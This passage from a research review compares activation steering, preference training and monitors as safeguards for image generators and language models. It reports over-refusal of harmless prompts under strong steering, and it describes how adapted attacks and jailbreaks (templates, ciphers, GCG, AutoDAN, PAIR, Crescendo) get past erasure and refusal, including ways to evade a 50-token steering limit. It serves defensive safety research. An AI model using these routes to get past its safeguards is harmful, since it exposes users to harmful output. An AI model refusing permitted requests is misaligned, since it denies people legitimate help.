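Some of the increase may come from differences between the two set-ups, as the first row suggests. But Li and colleagues saw a similar increase within their own set-up. Their version of AdvUnlearn produced nudity for 15.5 percent of the prompts before UnlearnDiffAtk adapted them and 64.8 percent afterwards. They had applied AdvUnlearn to the denoising network, although it works best on the text encoder. AEGIS did better, at 12.1 percent against P4D and 8.5 percent against UnlearnDiffAtk.

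*TINA* (2026) explains that most erasure methods break the link between text and picture without removing the underlying visual knowledge. This may be one reason erased models remain vulnerable, since a new prompt can reach that knowledge by another route.

Adapted attacks have also defeated early steering methods. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) designed an attack for each of seven safeguards and tried to recover ten kinds of suppressed object. The attacks raised the average recognition rate from 28.6 to 76.2 percent against a negative prompt, and from 23.0 to 79.5 percent against Safe Latent Diffusion at its Medium setting. The rate without any safeguard was 77.9 percent, so the attacks undid essentially all of the suppression. Erasure did only somewhat better. The rate rose from 0.2 to 60.1 percent with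 ESD and from 2.9 to 59.4 percent with UCE.

Pham and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the weights and knew which safeguard was in use. Someone with that access could run the generator without steering, so the results for the two steering methods are mainly a warning about hosted services. Users of such a service would have much less information to help them find adversarial prompts, and may succeed less often.

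A few results are more encouraging. *SAeUron* (2025) blocks a concept's sparse autoencoder features inside the generator while it runs, and its suppression weakened only slightly in a test with prompts optimised by UnlearnDiffAtk. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) adds a projection to models whose weights have already been changed, and tests the combination against attacks re-optimised for that defence. In a separate test without re-optimised attacks, three independently made versions of the projection let through 0, 3.3 and 6.7 percent of 60 attacks, so chance variation between versions of one defence can be as large as the small differences between leading methods.

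*TEA* (2026) still describes training-free methods as vulnerable to adversarial prompts. TraSCE and the *Decoupled Safety Control* add-on did much better than the early steering methods, but their results, like Kim and Ghadiyaram's, come from tests on released prompts. Jain and colleagues assume an attacker can send any prompt and try any random starting noise, and so could adapt to TraSCE, but their prompt sets don't test this. They acknowledge that their explanation of guidance collapse could help attackers design stronger attacks, and they warn against treating TraSCE as a complete guarantee of safety.

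## Do steered language models withstand adversarial prompts?

Adversarial prompts for language models, often called jailbreaks, are written to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. To make these attacks harder, an operator can steer the model towards refusal. But steering for some other purpose, such as tidier formatting, may weaken refusal without the operator noticing.

The simplest attacks wrap a harmful request in a fixed template, such as one that asks the model to play a character or forbids it to apologise. Others disguise the request in code, a cipher or a less common language. The most demanding attacks search for wording that gets the model to comply, either by using the model's weights or by having another language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal.

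### Amplifying a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft that had already had extensive safety training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after layer 6, which gave them 24,576 features. To find one for refusal, they took a single answer in which the model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail and kept the features that were active on at least two of its tokens, which left fewer than 100. They amplified these features on 250 other prompts and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals. Then they held its activation at 10 or 12 while the model wrote.

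The table compares this with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The first two rows use prompts from the WildGuard test set, and all figures are percentages:

| | No steering | Safety prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Success of a multi-turn attack | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
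| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Steering made the model refuse more often overall, but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Without steering, the model refused harmful prompts 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones. This gap was 50 points with the steered feature set to 10 and 28 points with it set to 12.

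The multi-turn attack, Crescendo, leads up to a harmful request gradually and builds on the model's own replies. The model resisted it slightly better with the safety prompt than with the strongest steering, and the prompt barely affected the exam scores. Steering lowered those scores even though the model never refused an exam question, so the feature must affect more than refusal.

Later methods choose their features from larger sets of examples. *REINS* (2026) describes several. One ranks features by how differently they respond to harmful and harmless prompts. Another selects features that are active when the model behaves well, which works only if the model already refuses some of the examples.

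### Adjusting the push to each prompt

A fixed push is too weak for some attacks and too strong for many harmless questions. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, therefore calculate its strength separately for each prompt. They start with harmful prompts and subtract the average activation on those the model answered from the average on those it refused. Attacks that lay further from refusal along this direction needed a stronger push, and the relationship was almost a straight line:

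$$\lambda_r = w\,p + b$$

Here $p$ is the prompt's position along the refusal direction, and $w$ and $b$ come from steering sample prompts until the model refuses. For example, if $w = -0.05$ and $b = 0.1$, a prompt at $-4$ gets a push of 0.3 and one at $-1$ gets 0.15.

Harmless prompts can also lie far from refusal, so this rule alone would make the model refuse too many of them. The method also measures each prompt's position along a harmfulness direction, which separates harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model answered. The safer the prompt looks, the larger the second coefficient $\lambda_c$ in

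$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c$$

The vector $v_c$ is the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the refusal direction. Both terms therefore move the activation along the same line, and the second can cancel some or all of the push towards refusal.

Zhao and colleagues tested three open models against seven kinds of attack. They also measured how often the models fully answered harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table compares their method with the conditional activation steering of Lee and colleagues, which checks each prompt and then applies a fixed push or none. All figures are percentages:

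| Model | Attacks blocked, unsteered | Conditional | Adaptive | Harmless answered, unsteered | Conditional | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 63.4 | 91.9 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4 | 42.0 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 91.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3 | 34.1 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |

(The paper prints 38.1 for the first figure, but the seven results behind it average 44.6.)

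Adaptive steering blocked far more attacks, and only Qwen became more reluctant to answer harmless questions. The difference was largest for requests written in cipher. The models blocked 75 to 88 percent of these with adaptive steering, but none with conditional steering or no steering. Conditional steering may have failed because its check doesn't detect that a disguised request is harmful.

"Adaptive" here means the defence adjusts to each prompt, but attackers can adjust too. Two of the seven attacks search for effective wording, and blocking them is stronger evidence if they searched against the steered model rather than the original. An attacker who knew the method could also search for wording that makes a harmful prompt look safe along the harmfulness direction, which would cancel the push.

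### Removing harmful concepts from multimodal models

Attackers can also hide harmful instructions in images when a model reads both pictures and text. In *DACO*, Luo, Yang and colleagues steer such models away from many harmful concepts instead of towards refusal alone. They collected more than 400,000 captioned pictures for about 15,000 concepts and computed a vector for each concept. They used these vectors to initialize a sparse autoencoder and to help label its features as desirable or undesirable. While the model writes its first 50 tokens, the method removes the undesirable features and strengthens the desirable ones.

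The table shows safety scores on JailBreakV, a fixed set of attacks. Another model judged each answer as safe (1), controversial (0.5) or unsafe (0). MMMU is a multiple-choice exam with pictures:

| Model | Safety, unsteered | Safety prompt | Steered | MMMU, unsteered | MMMU, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.543 | 0.622 | 0.841 | 54.6% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.203 | 0.310 | 0.803 | 34.6% | 33.1% |
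| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.649 | 0.755 | 0.970 | 66.3% | 62.0% |

In the Qwen model, over-refusal rose only from 9 to 11 percent, compared with 18 percent for adding and subtracting fixed vectors and 22 percent for the safety prompt. Steering added about 15 percent to the time per token. These results are much better than those for Phi-3 Mini, but they come from fixed prompts, which can make a safeguard look stronger than it is, as they did for image generators. An attacker who knew about the 50-token limit could try to delay the harmful part of the answer. The method did work on role-play prompts that delay the harmful part, but those prompts weren't written to exploit the limit.

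A defensive vector can also come from a model trained to resist attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) computes the average difference between such a model's activations and those of the original, undefended model. Adding this vector to the original model made it refuse more jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model undid the defence. Moderate steering caused few false refusals, but at the highest strength the original model refused about 21 percent of harmless prompts.

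### Steering for another purpose

Operators steer models for many reasons unrelated to refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured how such steering affects a model's defences. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5). They used the method of Panickssery and colleagues to make vectors for traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy and openness. The researchers sent the models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both as written and in two simple templates, one that forbids the language of refusal and one that dictates how the answer must begin.

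Depending on the vector, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In an extreme case, steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4 to 42 percent on plain requests, and to 80 percent when combined with a simple attack. Most changes on plain requests were below 15 points. The Qwen model's average change over all vectors and strengths was 3.3 points on plain requests and 20.6 points under the attack that dictates the opening words.

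The effects didn't always match what the traits mean. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made the models easier to attack, as one might expect of more agreeable models. But the vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models.

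Few operators would want to strengthen these traits. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) chose two goals that a company might have. They built one vector to reduce unnecessary refusals, from 100 harmless instructions paired with the openings of refusing and complying answers. They built the other to make the model answer in JSON, a standard data format, from prompts with and without an instruction to do so. The first lowered Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless prompts from 18 to 1 percent, and the second raised its share of valid JSON from 69 to 81 percent.

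Both vectors also weakened refusal of harmful requests. On the 400 plain requests in HarmBench, the compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2 to 38.5 percent, which is perhaps unsurprising because the vector opposes refusal. The JSON vector's effect is more worrying because formatting has no obvious connection with safety. It raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0 to 11.5 percent.

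Xiong and colleagues also used attacks that kept rewriting each request in response to the steered model's answers. The attacker could see only text and couldn't change the steering, much like a user of a hosted service. These are the success rates against Llama 2 7B:

| Attack | Requests | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined persuasion strategies | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
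| Repeated rewriting | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Rewriting with a branching search | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The increases for the JSON vector in the last two rows are only two and three extra successes out of 50 requests, which could be chance. The increases in the first row are much more reliable.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering makes models less safe by changing the start of an answer. When they compared the steered and original models' probabilities for each next token, the difference was largest in the first few tokens, where a safety-trained model usually begins to refuse. A model steered towards JSON output is likely to open with a bracket instead of an apology, and then tends to continue that answer. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens.

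In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, steering also moved about 60 percent of the harmful prompts into the region of the harmless ones. This is weaker evidence because the plotting method distorts distances. In a preliminary test, the damage was smaller when the examples used to make the compliance vector included harmful prompts.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the damage?

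Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. If a steering vector points partly against the model's refusal direction, adding it also weakens refusal. They measured this overlap as the cosine between the two directions and compared it with how quickly the attack success rate changed as steering strength increased. Under the attack that dictates the opening words, overlap explained 85 to 91 percent of the variance in that rate of change in five of the six models, but only 2 percent in the smallest, Qwen 3B.

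This seems to contradict the finding by Ong and colleagues that overlap with the refusal direction doesn't predict how much steering changes refusal. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 3B to 32B | Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Vectors | Traits such as self-awareness and sycophancy | Assistant behaviours such as empathy and using analogies |
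| Outcome | Attack success under a template attack | Strictness of refusal, as scored by a judge, on ordinary and borderline prompts |
| Correlation with overlap | −0.92 to −0.95 in five models, 0.15 in the smallest | −0.22 to −0.11 |

A negative correlation with attack success means that vectors closer to the refusal direction made the model safer. Ong and colleagues measured refusal instead, so the same relationship would have produced a positive correlation. Their 95 percent confidence intervals reach no higher than +0.19. This rules out the moderate positive correlation that an operator would need to use overlap with the refusal direction as a safety check, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

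The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, since both groups tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The difference in what they measured probably matters more. Ong and colleagues averaged over 96 prompts, of which only 16 were borderline requests and none were jailbreaks. A vector could weaken refusal under attack but barely change the answer to an angry customer. They also used more vectors, 46 to 51 per model. Li and colleagues' statistics imply only about nine per model, and if some of those pushed strongly toward or away from refusal, a clear linear trend would be easier to find.

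Even where overlap with the refusal direction predicts the damage, it may not cause most of it. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their steering vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15 to 25 percent in the five larger models. Overlap can correlate strongly with the damage and still cause little of it. Suppose that every vector that pushes against the refusal direction by $x$ also pushes against other safety-related directions by $4x$. The total damage is then $5x$, so $x$ predicts it perfectly, but removing the refusal direction prevents only a fifth of it. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers may restore some of the removed component.

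### Correcting the vector

If the usual refusal direction is the wrong one to remove, an operator could search for the right one. Li and Kasneci learn a direction $r$ and project it out of the steering vector. They adjust $r$ so that the steered model is at least as likely as the original model to begin its answer to a harmful request with typical refusal words. The corrected vector must also produce nearly the same text as the original vector on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests. Each of these two constraints has a weight that rises automatically while the vector violates it and falls once the vector satisfies it.

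The constraints are essential. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the attack success rate by 18.4 points, and the full method cut this increase to 1.6 points. Removing the constraints lowered the rate to slightly below the unsteered model's, but false refusals rose by 50 points and the model lost the intended behaviour.

Li and Kasneci corrected vectors for three traits: power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They then tested them with plain requests and six kinds of attack. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, followed by the rate for the worst combination of trait and attack:

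| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Steered | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

The corrected vector made Qwen 7B safer than it was without steering. It did more than remove a harmful side effect because the method's objective also rewards extra refusal when the constraints allow it.

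The search for $r$ used only plain requests and three template attacks. The other three attacks were new to the method, and all of them search for effective wording. The next table shows how many percentage points steering added to each one's success rate, before and after the correction:

| New attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimises a string of tokens) | +5.6 → −10.5 | +16.9 → +0.7 | +12.4 → +1.9 |
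| AutoDAN (evolves readable prompts) | +16.2 → −19.2 | +36.7 → +2.5 | +14.3 → +0.1 |
| PAIR (rewrites after each answer) | +5.5 → +1.4 | +8.0 → +2.1 | +8.2 → +1.5 |

This is good evidence that the correction isn't limited to the templates used to find it. But all three attacks are general-purpose and predate the method, so they don't show how well the correction would withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

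On average, the corrected vectors still kept 88 percent of the intended effect in Qwen 14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, false refusals were never more than 3.2 points above the unsteered level. In a test on Qwen 7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success by a further 1.9 points but more than halved the intended effect.

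These results partly support both sides of the dispute. As Li and colleagues argued, a component of the steering vector causes much of the damage, but its overlap with the usual refusal direction doesn't reliably show operators what to remove. The correction also requires separate training for each vector. Xiong and colleagues advise operators to attack the steered model themselves before release, and again whenever they change the vector, the layers or the strength, whether or not they use the correction.

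## Steering and training compared on equal terms

Steering usually outperformed fine-tuning in the comparisons that Wehner and colleagues collected, but most of those comparisons came from papers proposing a steering method. In a fair comparison, both methods are applied to the same model with the same examples, tested with the same attack prompts, and judged on how much they harm ordinary use as well as how many harmful answers they prevent. Both also need to be tuned with similar care, which is harder to check.

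### Preference training against three kinds of steering

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) comes closest to comparing steering and training on equal terms in language models. It uses three open models that already had some safety training (Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B) and the same 5,406 harmful or sensitive prompts for each, with one safe and one unsafe answer per prompt. Preference training by DPO treated the safe answer as preferred and the unsafe one as rejected, while the steering methods used the same pairs as contrasting examples.

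Two of these methods add a fixed vector. Contrastive steering gets it from a difference of averages, and probe-based steering from a linear classifier.

Flow-based steering trains a small network instead. The network takes an activation and returns a velocity, the direction and speed at which that activation should move. The method then moves the activation in $N$ short steps over a total time $T$:

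$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v(h_k, t_k)$$

Here $t_k$ is the time at step $k$. If $v$ always returns the same vector, this is ordinary steering with strength $T$. Now suppose safe activations lie around 5 on one coordinate and the network has learned the velocity $5 - h$. With $T = 1.5$ and three steps, an activation at 1 moves to 3, then 4, then 4.5, while one at 4 ends at about 4.9. A fixed vector that moved the activation at 1 to 4.5 would move the one at 4 to 7.5. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) developed the version that Guan and colleagues adapted.

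The table gives percentages averaged over the three models. In the role-play attack, called AIM, the attacker asks the model to answer as an amoral character. In refusal suppression, the attacker forbids the usual language of refusal. "After" means after further fine-tuning on 20,000 harmless examples.

| Method | Role-play attack, before | After | Refusal suppression, before | After | Harmless questions refused, before | After |
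|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.1 | 73.5 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 20.5 | 16.9 |
| Preference training | 2.7 | 43.6 | 1.7 | 14.9 | 27.7 | 17.5 |
| Contrastive steering | 40.7 | 73.9 | 29.1 | 39.8 | 21.7 | 16.4 |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9 | 73.5 | 28.9 | 39.1 | 20.3 | 16.4 |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8 | 60.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 28.1 | 30.8 |

Before the extra fine-tuning, preference training stopped nearly all the attacks and the fixed vectors stopped almost none. Flow-based steering stopped about a quarter of the role-play attacks and made the models refuse about as many harmless questions as preference training did.

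Both methods had a large side effect on the smallest model that is hard to see in the averages. Preference training raised the model's refusals of harmless questions from 47.6 to 69.2 percent, but changed the other two models' refusals by only 2 points. Flow-based steering lowered the smallest model's score on the MMLU exam from 57.6 to 43.2 percent, while the larger models scored slightly higher with steering than without. Averaged across the three models, preference training lowered MMLU scores by less than a point and scores on a programming test from 74.7 to 71.3 percent.

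Preference training also carried over better from one kind of harm to another. When Guan and colleagues trained Llama only on examples of toxicity, the success rate of attacks on general safety fell from 37.3 to 9.3 percent. Flow-based steering built from the same examples lowered it to 32.9 percent.

### How much data each method needs

Supporters of steering often say it needs few examples. Guan and colleagues tested this on the smallest model by varying the number of pairs. Without any safeguard, refusal suppression succeeded 34.9 percent of the time.

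| Pairs | Preference training | Contrastive steering | Flow-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 34.5% | 31.8% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 34.3% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 34.3% | 26.9% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 34.9% | 25.6% |

Flow-based steering did better than preference training with up to 500 pairs, but preference training barely worked as a safeguard at those sizes, and steering still let through more than a quarter of the attacks. Steering barely improved beyond 200 pairs. Larger sets also gave preference training more optimisation steps, so the table shows what an operator would get in practice, not the effect of data alone.

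The quality of the pairs mattered for both methods. Preference training on all 63,094 pairs left an attack success rate of 9.9 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the filtered subset of 5,406. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) found that a vector built from the safety examples used to train Tülu 3 8B steered that model better than vectors built from outside datasets. The same examples also worked best on a Llama model, so the advantage may come from their quality rather than from their use in training Tülu.

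### What is left after harmless fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model again for their own product. In Guan and colleagues' test, the extra fine-tuning undid much of the preference training, raising the role-play attack's average success rate from 2.7 to 43.6 percent. That was still lower than with any of the steering methods.

The loss occurred even though the new data contained no requests for harmful answers, and it varied greatly between models. In Llama the rate rose only from 0 to 2.9 percent, but in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen it rose from 6.7 to 86.9 percent. In the original Qwen model, which had only its developer's safety training, it rose from 23.3 to 96.2 percent.

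Steering didn't reliably keep working after the update either. In Llama, flow-based steering at layer 16 let through 15.3 percent of role-play attacks before the update and 9.9 percent afterwards. At layer 8 it let through 7.7 percent before and 71.2 percent afterwards, so an operator who chose the layer by its initial results would have picked layer 8. Guan and colleagues kept the old steering vectors and networks after the update, as they kept the old preference training. An operator could rebuild a simple vector within minutes, so this part of the test may understate how well steering can be maintained.

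They then added a monitor to the weakened 14-billion-parameter model. The monitor, a linear probe, scores every token of a finished answer for harm, averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and takes the highest average. If that average exceeds a threshold, the user gets a fixed refusal instead of the answer. The average success rate of the two attacks fell from 50.0 to 4.2 percent, while refusals of harmless questions rose only from 10.8 to 12.4 percent. Asking the model to rewrite the flagged answer safely worked equally well.

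The probe reads activations but doesn't change them, so this result supports monitoring and not steering. When Guan and colleagues responded to an alarm by steering harder instead, attacks sometimes succeeded more often. The monitor also needed a lot of computation in this test, because a separate 32-billion-parameter model had to process every answer again to produce the activations. A probe that reads the activations of the model writing the answer needs about 760,000 times less computation than a specialised text monitor. But text monitors detected harmful answers slightly more accurately, and in a test on the smallest model they blocked attacks about as well as the probe.

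Guan and colleagues conclude that representation engineering generally doesn't replace preference training or text monitors. They recommend steering when good safety data is scarce and probes when the model's activations are available.

### Did steering get a fair trial?

That conclusion depends on the choice of steering methods. Both fixed vectors were scaled to length 1 and added at strength 1, which may have been too weak to matter. In a later test on the smallest model, raising the strength of contrastive steering to 4 at one layer lowered attack success from 60.6 to 51.4 percent, and the model refused fewer harmless questions. In the 14-billion-parameter model, lengthening the flow at one layer from $T = 0.7$, the value in the main test, to $T = 1.5$ lowered attack success from 26.3 to 17.2 percent.

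The direction of the steering was a problem as well as its strength. At layer 16 of Llama, contrastive steering at strength 4 made the model refuse less instead of more. It raised attack success from 38.8 to 61.8 percent and almost eliminated refusals of harmless questions. One possible reason is that the vector came from the last token of each finished answer. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from the tokens just before the answer, where the model is about to refuse or comply.

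The study didn't test that refusal direction, or any method that adjusts its strength to each prompt. Zhao and colleagues' adaptive steering blocked most attacks on the same Llama model, though the attacks were different. Guan and colleagues' study therefore shows that preference training beats the three steering methods it tested by a wide margin, but a better method might close much of the gap. Guan and colleagues also used fixed attack templates that nobody adapted to the safeguards, and some of their results come from a single training run.

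### Adding a concept instead of suppressing one

Steering has a longer record of fair tests at making a model talk about something. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a test from hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method got up to 144 examples per concept and had to bring the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

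$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by forcing the concept into nonsensical text.

These are the scores for steering at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. The bottom two methods are from 2026, and the first of them steers every layer. LoRA is fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights.

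| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the concept | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Steering that imitates a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Flow-based steering | 1.025 | 1.185 |

In a 2025 comparison, a plain instruction beat every steering method tested. The difference-of-averages method was still among the best at detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a direction that detects a concept well can be poor at producing it.

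Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the test was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabelled features by checking which ones were active in posts with a given tag on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and chose a strength for each feature separately. On several of the site's forums, steering then scored about as well as the published figure for LoRA, though it still trailed prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because that figure came from other concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than in a product.

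Another response was to learn from the prompts that were winning. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran a model on the same answer with and without an instruction to show some trait, and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas a steering vector changes them all equally. Their method therefore computes a separate strength for each token from its activation:

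$$h' = h + a\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

The vector $z$ is the steering direction, and $a$ is the overall strength. Training fits $z$, $w$ and $b$ so that the steered activations match the prompted ones. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2 for one token and −1 for the next, steering adds $2az$ to the first token's activation and nothing to the second's.

Steering with a strength that varies by token beat prompting on both Gemma models when applied at every layer. But a version with the same strength for every token, trained the same way, scored 0.783 and 1.053, so much of the improvement over older vectors came from the training and from steering every layer. Steering also made the smaller model's answers noticeably less relevant to the instruction. On a test of formatting instructions, the larger Gemma followed 85.7 percent of them with prompting and 71.9 percent with the best steering. Using a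 prompt and steering together raised this to 93.1 percent.

Jin and colleagues got the highest scores with a single network that reads a description of the concept and steers accordingly. On concepts it wasn't trained on, it scored 1.015 with the smaller Gemma model and 1.113 with the larger, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. The lead in the larger model is too small to mean much. The network has 98 million parameters for the smaller Gemma and 255 million for the larger, and it needed between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to overtake prompting. The language model's weights stay fixed, but this kind of steering needs much of the data and training that steering was supposed to avoid.

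### How a model's training affects steering

Operators always steer a model that somebody has already trained, although most comparisons treat steering and training as alternatives. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the type of training matters. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: by imitating good answers, by imitating answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and by preference training. Then they added refusal vectors.

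Steering Gemma at the layers where the refusal direction was strongest lowered attack success by 18.8 points when the model had been trained with reasoning, but by only 8 points when it had been trained by plain imitation. The preference-trained Gemma was already hard to attack and refused too many harmless questions. Steering it away from refusal reduced those refusals from 31.2 to 20.4 percent, with only a marginal increase in successful attacks.

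The choice of model mattered at least as much. Steering left Gemma's MMLU scores nearly unchanged after all three kinds of training, while Llama's fell from between 28.5 and 35.5 percent to between 0 and 4 percent at strength 10. These Llama models were weak even before steering, since guessing gives about 25 percent, and the same strength may affect one model much more than another. Still, an operator who retrains or replaces a model can't assume that the old steering settings will work.

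### What each approach costs

Neither preference training nor a fixed steering vector noticeably slows a model, and a prompt adds only a few tokens. Jin and colleagues' network runs three times per token, which adds roughly a tenth to the computation, estimated from its parameter count. Image guidance slows generation more. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lets the operator apply the safety correction at fewer steps, which saves time but reduces safety somewhat.

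A simple vector is quick to prepare, but finding a suitable layer and strength takes longer. Guan and colleagues tried four layers for each steering method in each model before their main test. Ostermann and colleagues rate prompting and vectors computed from differences of averages as needing little data and computation. They rate trained vectors as mixed and sparse autoencoders as needing a lot of both. These ratings summarise other papers and are only a rough guide.

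Steering is also easy to reverse, as are prompting and some fine-tuning. An operator can keep a LoRA add-on in a separate file and load it only when needed. Guan and colleagues merged theirs into the weights, but could have kept it separate. Steering therefore has a clear advantage mainly when the strength has to change from one request to the next, or when the operator needs a new concept at once and a prompt isn't reliable enough.

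### The missing comparison for images

Image generators seem to lack an equally well-matched test of guidance against preference training. Jain and colleagues used the same prompts to attack steered generators and generators with concepts erased, but they didn't give the methods the same data. None of the models in their main table had preference training.

Some preference-trained image generators are suitable for this comparison. *AlignGuard* (2024) applies DPO to pairs of similar pictures, one safe and one unsafe, and trains a separate LoRA add-on for each category of harm before merging them. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, and reduced the number of exposed body parts detected in images generated from the I2P prompts from 646 to 15. CASteer, which steers with fixed vectors, reduced the count from 646 to 7. This suggests steering can compete with training on ordinary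 prompts, but the two results come from separate papers and neither was measured under attack.

*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a common test. It evaluates preference training, fine-tuning and methods that need no training under one protocol, although only the preference methods share the same data. The paper mainly addresses the poor performance of ordinary preference training on generators that finish in a few steps. Ordinary preference training rewards the model for predicting the noise in a safe picture better than the noise in an unsafe one, but in these generators the noise error is a poor guide to the finished picture. The paper's method compares the finished pictures that the model predicts from two neighbouring steps, and trains these predictions to agree for the safe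 picture and disagree for the unsafe one. This takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card, so preference training isn't always slow.

Combining the two approaches may also be harder than Schramowski and colleagues' results with filtered data suggested. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tested guidance on four versions of a generator that had already been through preference training to avoid unsafe pictures, and found it ineffective. This is probably because the training had changed how the generator responds to the name of the unwanted concept, and guidance relies on that response.
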